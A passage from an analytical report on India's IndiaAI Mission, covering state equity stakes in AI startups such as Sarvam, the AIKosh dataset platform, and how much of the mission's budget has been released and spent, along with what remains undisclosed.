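The alternative is for the state to take shares. In June 2025 MeitY was considering stakes of 2% to 4% in startups that received GPUs, according to founders cited in Das (2025), *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table*. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government would take a smaller stake in Sarvam, 1% to 2%, through convertible instruments, which turn into shares later. This would happen alongside a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion.

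That range fits the size of the support. At about ₹90 to the dollar, the ₹148 crore left after the subsidy is worth $16 million, or 1.1% of $1.5 billion. The full ₹246.72 crore would buy 1.8%. The government may therefore be converting some or all of its support into shares at roughly the price private investors paid. In August 2026, veda.ng still listed the contracts and any converted stake as unverified.

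Investors have reasons to dislike the state taking a stake, since issuing new shares dilutes their holdings and a government shareholder could slow a later sale. Rivals have a better reason, because a government that owns part of Sarvam has a motive to favour it when awarding contracts. Sarvam works with the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and has agreed to develop data centres with the states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu. The state would gain little control in return, because a holder of 1% or 2% can't normally block the other shareholders' decisions.

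The government can get both open models and equity from a company, and it seems to be getting some of each from Sarvam. The open models are probably worth more to the public, because every Indian developer can use them. A 2% stake at that valuation is worth $30 million, a small sum for the Indian state.

### AIKosh

AIKosh is the mission's attempt to provide training data for AI models. Before it opened, Indian datasets were scattered across ministries, according to IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data*.

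According to Entrepreneur India's *Government Launches AI Kosha to Strengthen AI Development*, AIKosh opened with 316 datasets, many of them for building and testing translation tools for Indian languages. By June 2025, the minister in charge put the number at 367. Like a count of GPUs, a count of datasets is a poor measure because it ignores differences between the items, so a small table counts as much as thousands of hours of recorded speech.

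The platform also offers models, software tools and a browser-based sandbox where users can experiment without setting up their own machines. Accredited organisations can offer data through an expression of interest, but the data must be non-personal. Users must sign in to access the material.

Early reactions were mixed. *AI Kosh*, a blog post from July 2025, praised the idea and found some interesting datasets, but complained that most pages were thin, signing in was compulsory and material was hard to find. Thin pages and hard-to-find material are ordinary faults in a site four months old, but the compulsory sign-in is a deliberate choice that stops researchers from checking whether a dataset is useful before they register.

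MediaNama's story on AIKosh was about privacy, according to veda.ng. A rule against personal data doesn't entirely remove the privacy risk. Even after the names are removed from health or location records, someone may still be able to identify people by matching the records with other data. The risk grows as a platform gathers more datasets.

### Whether data deserved more money

Sarvam's six-month compute bill alone was almost a quarter larger than the datasets platform's whole five-year budget.

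Sahdev gives three reasons good Indian data is getting scarcer. Machine-written text is filling the web, and models trained on it tend to lose rare words and regional usage first. Much knowledge exists only in the speech of old people, whose grandchildren are switching to more widely spoken languages. Tighter privacy laws also make it more expensive to collect material from people. He wants the government's next spending to go towards paying people to record their languages, with consent, and digitising court records, theses and All India Radio tapes.

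The part about speakers is the hardest to answer, because nobody can record a language after its last speakers have died, whereas a startup that can't get GPUs this year can rent them next year. Nvidia's work in India also supports the point about machine text. The company has published a dataset of 21 million invented Indian people, generated from census data. Such a dataset can copy the population's statistics but can't supply words that nobody has recorded.

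However, Sahdev's argument doesn't support giving more money to AIKosh in its current form, because AIKosh gathers existing datasets and his proposals are mostly about making new ones. That would require field workers, archives and rules on consent. Consent is also the problem with his suggestion that Bhashini, the government's translation service, could serve as a record of Indian languages. The service reportedly handled around 2.5 billion requests in 2026, but people who ask for a translation haven't agreed to let anyone train a model on their words.

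Some gains may not require more data or GPUs. IndicShift's reported improvement of 5% to 8% came from a better way of representing the scripts, using the same compute. Small research teams can do that kind of work, but researchers, students and fellows had received less than 1% of the compute subsidy.

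## What has been spent and what has been disclosed

By October 2026, IndiaAI had committed ₹1,275 crore in compute subsidies, more than three times the total it had received by the previous February. Both figures can be right, because the government often commits money long before it pays.

### From outlay to payment

The ₹10,371.92 crore outlay is a ceiling for the whole programme, and none of it reaches IndiaAI automatically. Each year MeitY asks the finance ministry for a sum, and the finance ministry sets the initial ("budget") estimate and the revised one. MeitY then releases money to IndiaAI in stages, and the accounts later record what was spent.

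In schemes with more than ₹100 crore a year, any money the body running the scheme hasn't spent by 31 March goes back to the government, according to MeitY's evidence to Parliament, printed in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). IndiaAI therefore can't carry unspent money over to the next year.

When MeitY announces a grant, it is promising future payments. It told the committee that it pays in instalments, after a review group has checked each project's progress. *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost* (Agarwal, 2025) reported one such announcement, of about ₹1,500 crore, in September 2025. That was nearly twice the mission's revised estimate for the whole year, so at least ₹700 crore of it could not be paid that year.

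The table gives the mission's figures in ₹ crore. The figures for releases come from MeitY's reply to the Rajya Sabha in February 2026, and the rest come from the committee's report.

| Year | Requested | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Released to IndiaAI | Expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173 | 21.79 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 379.15 (to 9 February) | 256.86 (to 31 December) |
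| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | – | – | – |

Published accounts often confuse these columns. TICE News' *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the mission had used ₹800 crore in 2025–26, but that was the revised estimate. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) put spending so far at roughly ₹1,100 crore, more than 85% of it on compute. This is far above any official figure for cash spending, so the magazine probably counted promised subsidies as payments. The parliamentary committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) lists the five-year allocations under the heading "Total Expenditure".

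### MediaNama's figure of 3.9%

The releases for the two years add up to ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay, matching MediaNama's April article. By 9 February the mission was nearly two-fifths of the way through its five years, and at a steady pace releases would have reached about ₹4,000 crore.

New programmes rarely spend at a steady pace, so the annual budgets are a fairer comparison. The same ₹400.94 crore is 16% of the original budget estimates for the two years and 41% of the revised ones. The 41% figure makes spending look closer to plan than it was, because the finance ministry had lowered the 2025–26 estimate in response to slow spending. The 16% figure is more useful because MeitY received everything it asked for in both original budgets, so they reflect the mission's own plans. However, the second year still had seven weeks to run.

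The Amazon and Microsoft commitments that MediaNama discussed are also promises, so the mission's outlay is a better comparison than the cash it had received.

No later official total for releases seems to be public, and in August 2026 veda.ng still listed the money received after 9 February as unverified. The outlay had apparently not changed by October, when Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) gave it as ₹10,371 crore.

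### The committee's findings and the ministry's answer

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented its budget report on 16 March 2026. It found that the mission had spent only 32% of its revised estimate by the end of December, and that its new budget was half of what MeitY had requested. The committee asked why spending was low. At a hearing in February, its chair, Nishikant Dubey, had urged MeitY to strengthen its financial discipline. Members asked why the promised 10,000 GPUs were late. The official count of onboarded GPUs had passed 38,000, but some members evidently didn't consider those GPUs delivered.

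MeitY answered that the mission was only in its second year, that its early work had gone into setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that activity had sped up in recent months. This is a good explanation for 2024–25, when IndiaAI was still running its first GPU tender. It is weaker for 2025–26, because MeitY already knew how much of this groundwork remained when it requested ₹2,000 crore for that year, and it then spent about an eighth of that amount in nine months.

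The committee's 32% looks inconsistent with the release figure, which implies 47% (₹379.15 crore out of ₹800 crore). Most of the difference is probably due to timing, since the release figure runs to a date 40 days later. The amounts released and spent can also differ slightly. In 2024–25, a complete year, IndiaAI received ₹21.79 crore but the accounts show expenditure of ₹19.24 crore, perhaps because it returned the rest. If the same 12% gap applied in 2025–26, it would explain about ₹44 crore of the ₹122 crore difference, leaving ₹78 crore for the extra 40 days.

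On that estimate, IndiaAI spent money about twice as fast in January and early February as in the previous nine months, which supports MeitY's claim that activity had sped up. But some of the increase may have paid for the India AI Impact Summit, a February 2026 conference that MeitY also said had affected its spending. Even at the faster pace, IndiaAI was unlikely to reach the revised estimate, because it would have had to spend another ₹421 crore in the last seven weeks of the financial year.

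MeitY blamed the smaller budget for 2026–27 on the finance ministry, which considers past spending, existing commitments and the approved outlay when setting budgets. Low spending in one year can therefore lead to a smaller budget the next, even if the bills are only late. MeitY said it would ask for more during the year. However, when the committee asked for its 2026–27 priorities, MeitY named five schemes, including semiconductors and cyber security, but not the IndiaAI Mission.

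The government also funds AI outside the mission. The Takshashila Institution points to the Research, Development and Innovation Fund, which has ₹1 lakh crore (₹1 trillion) over six years and will spend some of it on AI. The mission's halved budget therefore doesn't show that the government has halved its total support for AI.

### Whether low spending means failure

It is tempting to conclude from the 3.9% that the mission is failing. There are three reasons to be careful.

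One explanation is that payments lag behind work. A team can be months into training a model before MeitY pays the next instalment of its grant. But lags affect most of MeitY's schemes, and the ministry as a whole had spent 64% of its revised estimate by the end of December, twice the mission's share. Even its semiconductor programme, which MeitY said was delayed by slow legal agreements, had spent 67%. The mission is younger than some of these schemes, which may account for part of the gap.

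Spending is also low because private suppliers own the GPUs. Adding a chip to the panel costs the government nothing until an approved user rents it, so 38,000 onboarded GPUs are compatible with ₹401 crore of releases. At the first tender's average price of ₹115.85 an hour and a 40% subsidy, running all 38,231 GPUs day and night would cost the government about ₹1,550 crore a year. Running only the 7,418 that IndiaAI's letter counted as in use would cost about ₹300 crore. The actual releases are much closer to the second figure. This clears the mission of the suspicion that money had gone missing or the GPU count was invented, but it also means that low spending on compute is partly a sign of low use.

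The mission also aims for a "sovereign" cluster of 3,000 GPUs, in addition to the suppliers' chips. Ownership is a weaker defence here, because if the government buys the cluster itself, it will have to pay for the hardware before anyone uses it.

Low GPU prices also reduce the subsidy due. MeitY says the first tender's prices were on average 42% below the market. If the ministry had budgeted at market prices, it would have saved 42% on compute, which is 44% of the planned outlay. That would be about 18% of the whole budget, assuming the annual budget follows the same split. By 9 February, however, releases for 2025–26 were 81% below the original budget, so low prices can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

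These reasons explain little about the rest of the programme, where the mission's results are better evidence than its spending. The clearest case is the teaching laboratories, for which MeitY had picked 27 sites by December 2024. In February 2026, according to veda.ng, it told the Rajya Sabha that 27 laboratories were running and that it had identified 543 more. Its target for 2025–26 alone was 120 in its evidence to the committee and 80 in the outcome budget. The laboratories were far behind either target, for reasons unrelated to GPU ownership or prices.

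So the low releases fit other evidence that the mission is well behind its plans, but they don't show that it has failed. It will probably also spend far less than its outlay allows. If it spent all of its revised estimate for 2025–26 and its budget for 2026–27, it would have used about ₹1,819 crore in three years, or 18% of the outlay. To use the rest by March 2029, it would have to spend nearly ₹4,300 crore a year, or somewhat less because FutureSkills has funding for eight years.

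The government's plan to buy five years of GPU time could raise spending quickly even if nobody used the GPUs, so the amount spent doesn't prove that the mission has succeeded or failed.

### What is public and what is not

MeitY publishes a good deal about the mission, but more about plans and approvals than about payments and results. The right-hand column of the table lists information that does not seem to be public.

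| Subject | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Allocation by pillar, yearly budgets and receipts | Spending by pillar |
| Compute | Prices, onboarded GPUs and approved subsidies | GPU-hours each recipient has used |
| Model builders | Names of the teams and some award sizes | Selection scores and full grant contracts |
| Equity | Press reports of government stakes | Contracts, share prices and shareholder rights |
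| Startup financing | Allocation and some programmes | Payments under each scheme |
| AIKosh | Datasets and models on offer | A detailed procedure for removing personal identifiers |
| Yearly targets | Targets for each pillar | A full list of those met |

The most important missing figures are probably those for spending by pillar, which a Rajya Sabha member asked MeitY for in December 2024. Without them, nobody outside the government can tell whether the safety pillar has received most of its ₹20.46 crore or almost nothing.

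The closest public figure for compute spending comes from Outlook Business, which reported that the mission had disbursed about ₹111.85 crore in GPU subsidies. The report appeared after the GPU count had passed 34,000, so no earlier than the end of May 2025. The figure may be approved subsidy rather than money paid, since Sarvam's reported ₹98.68 crore alone would make up most of it.

Information about users is also incomplete. News On AIR, the state broadcaster's news service, reported in March 2026 that 27 of the 190 approved projects belonged to researchers or academic institutions. The compute portal shows the subsidy approved for each recipient, but an approval doesn't show how many hours of compute a team used. About two-fifths of the GPUs that IndiaAI had assigned to users were not in use when it wrote to its suppliers.

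On AIKosh, veda.ng credits MediaNama with pointing out that MeitY had not published a procedure to match the risk that personal identifiers remain in public datasets. MeitY had included anonymisation guidelines in its targets for 2025–26. It told the committee that it had already met "many" of that year's targets but did not say which.

The committee could have pressed harder for this information. In the same report, it recommended that the authority behind Aadhaar publish transparent reports on its use of funds. For the IndiaAI Mission, it recommended consultations with academics, environmentalists, budget experts and others.

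MeitY has a reasonable case for keeping some of the contracts private, because a startup's agreement may contain technical plans or prices that would help its competitors. But the ministry could publish the size of the state's stake, what it paid and the conditions for further payments without revealing those details. MediaNama reported, citing the Economic Times, that Sarvam's support took the form of compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must turn into shares. The public can't judge whether that was a good bargain without knowing the conversion price.

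The same problem has arisen with a second company, Soket. According to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026), the mission led an investment round that also included Bajaj Finance, a large Indian lender. The whole round is worth some ₹243 crore at about ₹90 to the dollar, but the mission's share and terms don't seem to be public. The deal may count as startup financing if the mission invested cash, or as compute spending if it converted subsidised GPU time into shares, as in Sarvam's case.
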